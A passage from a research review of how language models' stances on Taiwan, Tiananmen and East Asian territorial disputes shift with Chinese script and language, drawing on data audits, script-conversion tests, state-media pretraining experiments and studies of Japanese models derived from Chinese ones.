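A third view is that a model that learns to predict both Simplified and Traditional Chinese text can use the characters as a clue to who is writing, and continue as that writer would. Simplified text about Taiwan comes mostly from mainland China, and Traditional text mostly from Taiwan and Hong Kong, where people write about the island differently. This would explain why Bolt gave opposite answers to the same sentence about Taiwan in the two scripts, a result that is hard to explain if a model stores its position purely by meaning. If this view is right, script would keep stances apart instead of carrying them between languages.

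A formula makes the argument more precise. Let s be a possible source of a text, such as a mainland or a Taiwanese writer. Then

P(yes | text) = Σ P(s | text) × P(yes | text, s), summed over all sources.

The characters change P(s | text), the model's estimate of who wrote the text. Suppose, for illustration, that mainland writers affirm that Taiwan is part of the PRC with probability 0.95 and Taiwanese writers with probability 0.05. If the model gives a Simplified sentence a 95% chance of being from the mainland, it affirms this with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.91. If it gives a Traditional sentence a 2% chance, the probability is about 0.07. Bolt's actual figures were 0.91 and 0.06. The model in this example only estimates what the two groups of writers would say and has no position of its own.

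On this view, mainland text should have little effect on the model's answers in Japanese. Kana are an even clearer sign of origin than Simplified characters, since nearly all Japanese speakers live in one country. The model would answer a Japanese question as Japanese writers do, even though mainland text also writes Taiwan as 台湾. A short text without kana, such as a headline, would be the exception.

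People also need to know the source of a Chinese text to understand its political terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of *tǒng* and *dú*, the two sides of the debate about Taiwan's future. In Taiwan, *tǒng* means unification and *dú* means independent sovereignty, but in the PRC they mean reunification and separatism.

### Script and framing on the web

The view works only if the two scripts come with different political content. Ko checked this in a sample of 740,000 Chinese documents from 2013 to 2024 in FineWeb-2, an open collection of web pages for pretraining. A program sorted the documents by script, then converted those that mention Taiwan to Simplified characters so that it could search them all for the same two lists of terms. One list contained PRC terms, such as 台湾当局 ("the Taiwan authorities") and 祖国统一 ("reunification of the motherland"). The other contained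 terms that treat the ROC as a state, such as 立法院 (the Legislative Yuan, its parliament) and 台湾总统 ("president of Taiwan").

| | Simplified | Traditional |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the sample | 626,143 | 113,857 |
| Documents that mention Taiwan | 35,050 | 17,781 |
| Share of these with a PRC term | 14.5% | 3.9% |
| Share of these with an ROC state term | 4.5% | 11.4% |

PRC terms were 3.7 times as common in the Simplified documents as in the Traditional ones. There were also twice as many Simplified documents about Taiwan, so about 88% of all documents with a PRC term were in Simplified characters. The difference also appears outside mainland and Taiwanese web addresses. On general domains such as .com, 13.9% of the Simplified documents and 3.8% of the Traditional ones had a PRC term.

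Some of the terms are ambiguous, and mainland media often put the names of Taiwanese institutions in quotation marks to deny their legitimacy. The contrast grew when Ko dropped the ambiguous terms and ignored those in quotation marks. PRC terms then appeared in 8.1 times as many Simplified documents as ROC terms did, but in about a fifth as many Traditional ones.

The audit shows that a model could learn to associate script with framing, but it doesn't show that any model did. Between 82% and 86% of the documents about Taiwan contained no term from either list, and a document can use a side's vocabulary without agreeing with that side. FineWeb-2 is also not the training data of either model that Ko tested.

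### The same statement in both scripts

Ko's main experiment used 22 pairs of statements: 16 on Taiwan's sovereignty, three on the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square and three controls about other countries. In each sovereignty pair, one statement fits the PRC's position that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China and belongs to the PRC, and that the ROC ceased to exist in 1949.

The other statement, which Ko calls the "ROC side", follows the ROC's constitution and the fact that the ROC's government runs Taiwan. Ko, who sits in the ROC's legislature, openly holds this position. Much of it is not in dispute. Taiwan has its own government, passports and military, and rejects the PRC's claim to rule it, as the Jackson School of International Studies' *Averting War* (2026) describes. But some of the ROC statements are opinions or predictions, such as that Taiwan could defend itself against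 an attack. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with Ko's reference answers rather than that it is accurate.

In one of Ko's pairs, the ROC statement denies that the PRC has jurisdiction over Taiwan, and the PRC statement claims that the island belongs to the PRC. The PRC statement is 台灣屬於中華人民共和國 in Traditional characters, and converting it to Simplified changes five of its eleven characters, giving 台湾属于中华人民共和国. Bolt's score for the pair (yes to the ROC statement minus yes to the PRC one) was +0.75 in Traditional and −0.84 in Simplified. The conversion therefore reversed both answers, since these scores are possible only if the model's probability of affirming the ROC statement fell from at least 0.75 to at most 0.16, and its probability of affirming the PRC statement rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.84.

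Ko ran the same test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table also includes results for a second version of the sovereignty pairs, which uses the PRC's full name and replaces "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)".

| Model and statements | Traditional | Simplified | English | Script gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, sovereignty | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 | 0.53 |
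| Bolt, sovereignty with ROC named | +0.73 | +0.24 | +0.69 | 0.49 |
| Bolt, 1989 | +0.34 | +0.20 | +0.43 | 0.13 |
| Bolt, other countries | +0.96 | +0.94 | +0.99 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, sovereignty | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, sovereignty with ROC named | +0.05 | −0.19 | +0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, 1989 | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.06 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, other countries | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.94 | 0.02 |

The gaps come from unrounded scores, so one differs slightly from the difference between the columns. The estimates are rough because there are only 16 pairs, but the main gap is well above zero for both models, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.73 for Bolt and 0.21 to 0.37 for Qwen. The gaps were similar in versions of the two models that other people had edited to refuse fewer questions.

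Both models were almost perfectly accurate on the control statements in both scripts, so poorer performance in Simplified Chinese does not explain the gap. The script made a difference only where mainland and Taiwanese writers disagree, as the view predicts.

Bolt's English score is almost the same as its Traditional one, so its Simplified answers stand out. Qwen leans toward the PRC overall, especially in Simplified characters. Chinese regulations forbid AI services to undermine "national unity", which may explain Qwen's low scores in general, but not the gap between scripts, since the rules do not depend on the script.

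The small gap for the 1989 statements is harder to explain. Mainland and Taiwanese accounts of the crackdown differ at least as much as their accounts of Taiwan, so a model that imitates its sources should have a large gap. Censorship may be the reason. If mainland websites carry little about the shooting, much of the Simplified text about it will come from writers abroad, and the script will be a weaker clue to the writer's view. Three pairs are too few to test this.

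The models can also be inconsistent within a single pair. In Traditional characters, Qwen's probability of answering yes was 0.92 for "Taiwan is part of the PRC" and 0.68 for its negation, for a score of −0.23. Bolt rejected both statements, with yes probabilities of 0.06 and 0.12 and a score of +0.06. With only one yes-or-no question, it is easy to mistake a tendency to agree or disagree for a political stance.

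Ko tested only two models, both with reasoning switched off and both compressed to about two bits per learned value so that they could run on a home computer. Models at full precision, or with reasoning switched on, could behave differently.

### What the name of the state changes

When the statements named the Republic of China (Taiwan), both models moved toward the ROC side in both scripts and in English. In Simplified characters, for example, Bolt affirmed "Taiwan is part of the PRC" with probability 0.91, but "the Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the PRC" with probability 0.23.

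Ko offers two explanations. Mainland writers constantly repeat that Taiwan is part of China, but they have little reason to write that the Republic of China is part of the PRC, because in their view the Republic of China no longer exists. The phrase the model has learned may therefore not cover the longer name. Or the longer name may suggest a Taiwanese writer, which would partly cancel the effect of the Simplified characters.

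If the name of the state mainly worked as a sign of origin, it should matter most in English, where the script gives no such sign. For seven of the pairs, only this name changed. Qwen's scores on these pairs rose most in English (by 0.36, compared with 0.19 in Traditional and 0.23 in Simplified), as expected, but Bolt's rose least in English (by 0.05, compared with 0.17 and 0.24).

The word "China" causes a similar problem. In the ROC's constitutional tradition, "China" can mean the Republic of China itself, so a Taiwanese writer could accept the statement "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China's territory" without accepting the PRC's claim. Bolt gave that statement a probability of 0.48 in Traditional characters, but only 0.03 when it named the ROC and the PRC. The same ambiguity affects Japanese, where the everyday word for the PRC is also just 中国.

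### Other comparisons of the two scripts

The script gap also appears in models other than these two. Ko reports that Hsiao (2026) had already converted statements about Taiwan from Traditional to Simplified characters and found that commercial models' answers moved toward the PRC's position. Ko took 14 of the pairs and the scoring method from that work.

Ko also cites a benchmark of ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed all ten in Traditional characters and only one in Simplified. The scoring is crude because it fails answers that contain certain phrases. When Ko applied the same rules to Bolt's answers, 64 of the 89 that failed did not assert the PRC's position, and most of those 64 only reported it or denied it. The exact numbers for Kimi K3 may therefore be misleading, but scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference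 of nine questions out of ten.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that in February 2026 an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, passed just two of ten very similar questions in Traditional characters. Web text can hardly have changed that much in a few months, so Moonshot may have changed how it selects or weights Traditional text, or trained the newer model differently for questions in that script.

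Outside politics, models separate the two scripts less clearly. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the definitions of 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan. A pineapple, for example, is *bōluó* on the mainland and *fènglí* in Taiwan. A model that relied on script to tell where a text comes from would give the mainland word when asked in Simplified characters and the Taiwanese word when asked in Traditional ones.

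Most of the models did much better in Simplified. When asked in Traditional characters, they repeatedly gave the mainland word for an average of 37.5 of the 110 terms. When asked in Simplified, they repeatedly gave the Taiwanese word for an average of only 4.4. Even models built for Traditional Chinese used mainland words in Traditional more often than Taiwanese words in Simplified. Lyu and colleagues found that these mainland words were relatively common even in collections of Traditional text, so the models may not have seen the Taiwanese words often enough.

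Mainland vocabulary evidently crosses into Traditional Chinese more easily than Taiwanese vocabulary crosses into Simplified. Script makes some answers more likely, but text in each script still influences answers in the other, and Simplified text, the larger body, has more influence. But the name of a fruit is not a political claim, and Taiwanese writers can use the mainland word for pineapple, *bōluó*, without contradicting anyone.

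Lyu and colleagues also asked the models to choose the best-qualified employee from a list of names, half typical of mainland China and half of Taiwan. Most models chose the Taiwanese names more often. But when the researchers wrote the same names in both scripts, most models preferred the Simplified versions. The models therefore had no general preference for one script, and small changes in the characters could reverse the result.

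Tokenization may be part of the reason. Most of the tokenizers split a name into more tokens in Traditional characters than in Simplified ones, so the model receives it in smaller and less familiar pieces. Splitting alone cannot easily explain Ko's script gap, because it would also have affected the control statements.

A chatbot in Taiwan was trained on text whose script did not match its origin. Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a trial version of the chatbot, which was based on Llama 2. A researcher had further trained the model on mainland data after only converting the Simplified characters to Traditional ones. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) reports that the chatbot's answers about Taiwan shocked the public. The academy took it offline and blamed inadequate and biased data.

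The model had learned from text that looked Taiwanese but had mainland content, so using Traditional characters did not keep out mainland stances. This supports the idea that a model learns what a script implies from the texts written in it. It also means that the separation between scripts depends entirely on those texts, and a developer can remove it by using a program to convert training text from one script to the other.

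### Comparisons of English and Mandarin

Studies that compare English with Chinese cover more models, but they usually do not report how much of the difference comes from the script. The most careful of them, *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested five Chinese models, five American and one French on seven disputes between the United States and China, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and trade.

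The researchers put each claim in two opposite forms, because a model that tends to agree can look biased. For example, one form is that an American promise to defend Taiwan would do more to keep the strait stable than to destabilise it, and the other is the reverse. They scored every answer from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States) and averaged the two forms, so a model that agrees with both scores zero.

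All 11 models favoured China more in Mandarin than in English, by 0.49 to 1.32 points, with an average of 0.84. Guey and colleagues repeated the test in Portuguese to check whether any language other than English would have this effect. The average shift toward China was only 0.12 points, and three of the models did not shift that way.

The developer's country had an effect of similar size. Chinese models averaged −0.75 and American ones +0.12. Switching to Mandarin moved American models about as much as Chinese ones. If political tuning by Chinese companies had caused this shift, it should have been much smaller in the American models. Text that companies in both countries collect from the Chinese web is a better explanation, but the study did not change any model's training, so it cannot establish the cause.

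Bolt's results suggest that some of this apparent language effect is a script effect. Kimi K3's sovereignty scores were +0.57 in English and +0.58 in Traditional Chinese, so a study that used only Traditional characters would have found no overall difference between the languages, while one that used only Simplified characters would have found a difference of about 0.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, describes the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking as highly censored in Chinese, but a figure for Chinese as a whole could hide a similar difference between the scripts.

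*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested Chinese only in Traditional characters. It found that 15 of 17 models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in Chinese and English, though not always in the expected direction. The Chinese model DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions in Traditional Chinese and only one in English.

The paper suggests that Chinese companies may deliberately train their models to spread the PRC's position to English speakers. A simpler explanation is that Traditional characters point to a Taiwanese writer and English does not. Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also scored slightly higher in Traditional Chinese than in English, by less than 0.1. For the two other Chinese models the paper highlights, the difference was a single question, which could easily be chance.

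### A clue to the source, or two spellings of a name

Ko's conversion shows that the characters alone can change an answer, but not how, because two different mechanisms would each produce a script gap. The model may infer from the whole text that the writer is from the mainland. Or it may infer nothing about the writer and have learned separate associations for 台湾 and 台灣, because they are different tokens and occur in different texts.

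The distinction matters most for Japanese, where the same script gap can support opposite predictions. If the mainland associations belong to the token 台湾, Japanese text may pick them up because it uses the same token, and the gap would be evidence that spelling carries stances between languages. If the model instead infers the writer's origin, kana should mark the text as Japanese and prevent this, and the gap would be evidence that writing keeps stances separate.

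Ko converted the statements and the instructions around them together, so the results cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would convert only the instructions and leave 台灣 unchanged in the statement. If the answer still moved toward the PRC's position, the token for Taiwan could not be the cause.

Individual characters in a Japanese sentence also give conflicting evidence of where it comes from. The Japanese name of the PRC, 中華人民共和国, has the Traditional 華 and the Simplified 国. Only Japanese writers regularly use this combination, so a model trained on a lot of Japanese would recognize the text as Japanese, but a model trained on little Japanese might not.

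The models' longer answers suggest that different kinds of training may produce different patterns. Ko asked each model four open questions about the Republic of China (Taiwan), three times each in Simplified characters, Traditional characters and English. Qwen used the phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close variant, in all 36 answers. Bolt used it in six of twelve answers in Simplified, one of twelve in Traditional and none in English.

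Alibaba seems to have taught Qwen to write the phrase in every language, which fits the view that a model learns a stance once. Bolt's use of the phrase depends on the script, as one would expect if it came from web text. One model can show both patterns, since Qwen's answers to the yes-or-no statements also differed by script.

Even for Bolt, the script gap could have causes other than web text. When asked in Chinese whether it supports Taiwan independence, Bolt usually replied only that NVIDIA's researchers had trained it, in Simplified characters even when the question was in Traditional ones. That reply almost certainly comes from NVIDIA's post-training. NVIDIA also used data generated by Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and two Qwen models, and Bolt could have picked up a script gap from that data. Ko tried and failed to remove the gap by shifting the model's internal values, and thinks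 Bolt more likely learned it from many separate passages than from one trained behaviour.

### State media in the training data

The web audit and the script gap are both correlations. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide part of the causal evidence in *State media control influences large language models*, where they add mainland news to a model's training.

The researchers started with two collections of text that the Chinese state had shaped, 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political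 leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest had spread elsewhere, so blocking those websites would not remove most of this text.

Companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same text in commercial models by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the test on newer models and found substantially higher rates.

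The main experiment used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had seen relatively little Chinese. The researchers gave separate copies of the model additional pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on the same topics and from the same dates
- a random sample of Chinese web text, without any articles of the other two kinds

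They then did ordinary post-training in English and compared each copy's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions with the base model's. All three kinds of text made the answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable than the base model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the copy trained on ordinary web text both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news called China a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted news denied that China is an autocracy and referred to "people's democracy".

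This is much stronger evidence of cause than an audit, because the researchers controlled what the model read. The comparison with unscripted news shows that the text's political line mattered, not just its subject or language. But the experiment concerned opinions of the Chinese government in general and did not compare the two scripts, so it does not show that such text produces a script gap.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. In a blind comparison of answers about China, nine human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of cases. Another comparison covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Models described the government more favourably in that language where the press was less free. These countries differ in many other ways, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive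 by itself.

The finding most relevant to Japanese appears on the study's companion website, where Waight and colleagues report that the additional pretraining on Chinese state media also changed the model's answers in languages other than Chinese. The effect was largest in languages with similar writing systems, which share more tokens with Chinese.

This is stance transfer, and it followed the writing system, as the view about shared tokens predicts. If characters kept the sources completely apart, training on mainland news would have affected only questions that looked mainland Chinese. But the result does not prove that shared tokens caused the transfer, because languages with writing similar to Chinese have usually borrowed many Chinese words too, and the experiment did not change the script while keeping the language the same.

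Llama 2 was trained on little Chinese text, which may also have made the effect larger. A model needs a lot of text from Beijing, Taipei and Tokyo to learn how their writers differ. Models trained on far more Chinese and Japanese may be better at keeping the stances separate, even though the two languages share characters.

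## What is known about Japanese

The three views' predictions differ most for Japanese and Korean. If shared tokens carry stances, training a model on Chinese text that says Taiwan belongs to the PRC should shift its answers more in Japanese than in Korean. If a model learns a stance once for all languages, its answers should shift equally in both. If it uses writing as a clue to the source, its answers should not shift much in either language, and should reflect the view most common in each language's country.

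No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a political claim and measured the effect in both Japanese and Korean. The available evidence comes from tests of finished models, and most of these tests compare only Chinese and English. Such tests can show that a model takes a stance in Japanese, but not how it acquired that stance.

### The same questions in Japanese and Korean

One small study, *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025), put the same questions to five models in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English. The models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, the Korean model Bllossom, a Japanese model from Rakuten, Meta's Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4. All five are now old, and the first four have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

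The first part had 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its name, its telephone code and the first article of its constitution. Each answer shows which country the model takes "your country" to mean. According to human raters, Qwen's answers fitted Japan for 47% of the Japanese questions and South Korea for 39% of the Korean ones. They fitted China for 11% of the Japanese questions, 13% of the Korean ones and 9% of the English ones. The characters that Japanese shares with Chinese evidently did not make Qwen more likely to answer about China.

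The second part covered four disputes, two of which involve China. One is over uninhabited islands in the East China Sea, called Senkaku in Japanese and Diaoyu in Chinese. Japan controls them, considers them an inherent part of its territory and says there is no dispute to settle. The PRC and Taiwan also claim them, and DW quotes the PRC's coast guard as calling them "China's inherent territory". The other is over Goguryeo, an ancient kingdom that covered parts of today's North Korea and northeastern China. A Chinese research programme, the Northeast Project, treated it as part of Chinese history, while South Korea regards it as Korean.

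Kim and Kim asked about each dispute in four ways: as an open question, as a question to a historian, as a true-or-false statement and as a choice between two countries. With five models, this gives 20 answers per dispute and language. Adding up the published answers gives these totals:

| Language of the question | Senkaku/Diaoyu: China | Senkaku/Diaoyu: Japan | Goguryeo: China | Goguryeo: South Korea |
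|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Korean | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Japanese | 8 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| English | 1 | 11 | 0 | 14 |

The remaining answers were neutral, irrelevant or refusals.

Japanese questions did not produce more answers in China's favour than Korean questions did in either dispute. Qwen, the only Chinese model, sided with China in six of its eight answers in Korean, five in Chinese, three in Japanese and none in English. The view that shared tokens carry political stances predicts the opposite order for Japanese and Korean.

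The island dispute is a poor test of that view, though, because the islands' Japanese name (尖閣諸島) and Simplified Chinese name (钓鱼岛) share no characters. Even the character for "island" differs (島 and 岛). Goguryeo is a somewhat better test, since 高句麗 in Japanese and 高句丽 in Simplified Chinese share two of three characters. Taiwan would be better still, but Kim and Kim did not ask about it.

The English results are hard to explain if the models take the same stance in every language. The models also did not simply repeat the view most common where a language is spoken. When asked in Japanese about another of the disputes, over islets that South Korea controls and Japan also claims (Takeshima in Japanese, Dokdo in Korean), they sided with South Korea in nine of 20 answers and with Japan in only two.

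With so few questions, a difference of one or two answers is not meaningful. Small models are also less reliable in Japanese and Korean than in English. The even split in Japanese on the Senkaku Islands could come from guessing.

### Chinese chatbots asked in Japanese

Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three big Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in Japanese, English and French produced almost the same results as questions in Mandarin. The chatbots either refused to answer or repeated the Chinese government's position.

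This is good evidence that the PRC's positions reach Japanese users, but not that shared characters are the reason, since the positions also appear in English and French, which don't use those characters. The organisation doesn't give separate figures for each language, so it could have missed a smaller difference between Japanese and English.

Some of the censorship also happens outside the model. When the testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, it started writing the name of the dissident Liu Xiaobo, and then the whole answer disappeared. A filter like this can block a name in any language, whatever the model has learned.

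DeepSeek became a political issue in Japan early in 2025. Japan Today's *Japan to outline steps for AI development, use amid DeepSeek rise* reports that the former defence minister Itsunori Onodera told parliament the chatbot had called the Senkaku Islands China's inherent territory under history and international law. He had presumably asked in Japanese. According to Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning*, ChatGPT answered the same question that the islands can be considered Japanese because Japan controls them and its sovereignty is internationally established.

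More recent answers are mixed. On the website of the AI company Opper, users can put a question to several models and compare their votes. One user asked in Japanese whether the Senkaku Islands are Chinese territory. DeepSeek V4 Flash voted no, for reasons close to the Japanese government's own: Japan declared sovereignty in 1895, has controlled the islands ever since, and faced no Chinese claim until the 1970s. A Qwen model also voted no. DeepSeek V4 Pro voted yes, but its only reason was that *hai* ("yes") is a common way to agree in Japanese. It did not address the islands, so counting its vote as a pro-China stance would be a mistake.

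When a user made a similar claim in Simplified Chinese, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 voted yes. Its explanation, also published by Opper, cited the Chinese government's position and the language of the question. GPT-5.2 voted no and called sovereignty over the islands disputed. In another Opper poll, on a similar claim in Japanese, all five models voted no.

GPT-5.1's explanation is what one would expect if a model uses the language of a question to choose whose view to give. But a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. The name used for the islands in the question was also a clue, since 钓鱼岛 is China's name for them and 尖閣諸島 is Japan's. These polls are anecdotal, and a proper test would have to vary the name and the language separately.

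Official work in Japan may eventually provide better data. A project presented on the Japan AI Safety Institute's site, in *偽情報・誤情報分科会* (2026), is preparing Japanese test questions on false information, partly to check whether models recognise a false premise. Stances on disputed territory would need a different kind of test, because each government has its own account of the facts.

### Japanese models built on Chinese ones

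Chinese models also reach Japanese users under Japanese names. A company can download a model such as Qwen, pretrain it further on Japanese text and release the result as its own. This costs far less than building a model from scratch. Qwen is also good at Japanese, and its licence allows commercial use.

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, counted 19 such models from six Japanese companies by the end of July 2025. Eleven had appeared that year, and all 19 descend from Qwen, a few by way of DeepSeek. Together they had been downloaded about 134,000 times. Some were registered as "domestic base models" in a programme of Japan's economy ministry, a label Ito and Takaguchi think calls for caution.

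The practice has continued with larger models. Coinlive reports that users found DeepSeek V3's settings in the files of Rakuten AI 3.0, which came out of the same government programme. Rakuten had said only that the model built on work from the open-source community. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, openly bases its Namazu model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

Ito and Takaguchi tested 25 models to find out whether Chinese political restrictions survive this kind of retraining. They used 300 questions, 100 from each of three categories: overthrowing the government and the socialist system, damaging national security or China's image, and splitting the country. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published in 2024. The test set helps companies prepare for China's safety requirements, under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in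 one part of the official test.

The researchers asked every question in Simplified Chinese and told the models to answer in Chinese. A program then searched the 7,500 answers for phrases that counted as refusals, such as "sorry" and "I cannot answer", or as reservations, such as "as an AI language model". The table shows the share of answers that contained either kind.

| Models | Number | Average | Lowest | Highest |
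|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0% | 67.0% |
| Japanese, based on Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0% | 35.7% |
| Western (Meta's Llama) | 4 | 5.8% | 0% | 21.3% |

The Japanese models vary widely around their average. Two never refused or expressed a reservation, one did so in 11% of its answers, and one in 35.7%. All four had additional pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone does not explain why the restrictions disappeared from only two of them. The developers may also have deliberately removed the restrictions in later training.

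A model can refuse a question because of ordinary safety training rather than politics. One of the questions asks how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a model with such training might well decline to help. Llama 2 13B, an American model, refused 21.3% of the questions, a higher rate than three of the four Japanese models.

The content of the answers is better evidence of inheritance. One Japanese model was asked how to support separatist actions within Taiwan's democratic movement. Its answer was that such activities violate the PRC's constitution and that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China". Another model's answer described the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent. Neither answer contains an apology or a refusal, so a search for such phrases could miss the answers that reveal a stance.

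*日本向けにファインチューニングされた中国系大規模言語モデルに北京の検閲は残るか？* (2025), an earlier conference paper by the same two researchers, tested four Japanese models based on Qwen with 50 sensitive questions, asking each question three times and again in Simplified Chinese. Only 3.5% of the answers were evasive, compared with an average of 15.2% for Chinese models in previous work. All the evasive answers came from one model. But when asked who Taiwan's president was, a model that gave no evasive answers replied that Taiwan has always been part of China. It named Tsai Ing-wen, but said that she should be called a "regional leader" because "president" is for the heads of sovereign states.

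Both studies used questions in Simplified Chinese. They show that a stance or restriction can survive Japanese retraining and reappear when somebody asks in Chinese. They do not show that it appears in Japanese, or that it passed from Chinese into Japanese. Ito and Takaguchi expect the effect to be smaller in ordinary Japanese use, but they left testing this for later work.

Some of the Japanese models replied in Japanese although the researchers had told them to use Chinese, which hints at how the two languages might mix. The program checked for refusals using a list of evasive phrases in Simplified Chinese, so it could have missed refusals in Japanese. The researchers looked through the answers and judged that this made little difference.

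One of the Japanese models also refused to answer the prompt 六四 ("six-four"), the usual Chinese name for the crackdown of 4 June 1989. The two characters are the same in Japanese and in simplified and traditional Chinese, so a Japanese user who typed only 六四 would send the model the same tokens as a Chinese user, with no kana to show the language. However, Japanese speakers usually call the event 天安門事件 ("the Tiananmen incident"), and a restriction tied to the Chinese name might not apply to the Japanese one.

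Sakana AI further trained Kimi K2.6 to avoid fewer topics and give less slanted answers, and named the resulting model Namazu. On the company's own test of whether answers stay neutral between countries' values, Kimi K2.6 scored 34.1% and Namazu scored 56.3%. The training therefore corrected part of the problem, but the scores do not show how many of the failures favoured China.

Models can also inherit restrictions through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it. Several of the 19 Japanese models were distilled from R1.

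In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese models were more likely to refuse a request about political activity in China than the same request about another country. The difference also appeared in models that anyone can download. The researchers explain that a filter in a company's online service affects only that service, while a restriction trained into the model goes with every copy. Japanese developers who build on these models could therefore inherit the difference.

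### What Chinese models say in other languages

If Chinese companies' political training affects every language equally, its effect in Japanese needs no special explanation. The best evidence on whether it does comes from English. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately, on topics from food to human rights. The questions were in English and Mandarin, not Japanese or Korean, although Japan and South Korea were among the countries.

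Claude, Anthropic's model, scored the answers from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or more meant that material about China had displaced much of the answer about the country asked about. In one case, Kimi was asked how Australia views the international order and soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The table shows how often answers scored 2 or more on the ten most sensitive topics.

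| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM behaved very differently in the two languages, so a single stance cannot be the whole explanation for them. Qwen showed no difference, which matters for Japan because many Japanese models come from the Qwen family. When asked in English about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. A model that does this in English could easily do it in Japanese too, even if the shared characters had no effect.

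The test put each question to each model only once, through a service that passes requests to different providers. Some providers may add their own instructions, so the results may not hold for a copy of the model that a Japanese company downloads.

The difference between Chinese and English also appears in models that process images as well as text. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine of them, some made outside China. All nine used the Chinese state's framing more often in Chinese than in English, by 3 to 26 percentage points, but overall they refused slightly less often in Chinese. Liu, Yu and colleagues likewise found that Chinese models tended to evade questions in Chinese instead of openly refusing them. Counting only refusals could therefore miss a difference in framing or evasion between Japanese and Korean.

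China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) also found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 showed more state bias in Chinese than in other languages. These comparisons leave a wide range of possible results for Japanese. On the topics CEIAS tested, Japanese could be close to English at 24%, close to Mandarin at 59%, or anywhere between.

### Regional news, shared words and developers' choices

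Even a clear difference between Japanese and Korean could have causes other than script, such as each language's own national history and news. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 21 disputed inventions in 12 languages, including Chinese and Korean but not Japanese. Across the disputes, asking in the language of an inventor's country raised the odds that models mentioned that inventor by about 80%. Bi Sheng, whom China credits with inventing movable type, appeared 19 percentage points more often in Chinese than in other languages. Choe Yun-ui, the Korean claimant, appeared 11 points more often in Korean.

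Any comparison of Japanese and Korean based on the Senkaku Islands is distorted, because Japan is a party to the dispute and South Korea is not. Japanese text will therefore contain far more arguments against China's claim, and a model could give fewer pro-China answers in Japanese than in Korean even if shared characters had carried some of China's position into Japanese. Goguryeo has the opposite problem, because South Korea is a party to that dispute and Japan is not. Taiwan and Tiananmen are fairer topics, since neither Japan nor South Korea is a direct party to either.

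Models that search the web can also answer differently in each language because they find different news. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour China. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their Mandarin answers and 24% of their English answers. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the news available in each language.

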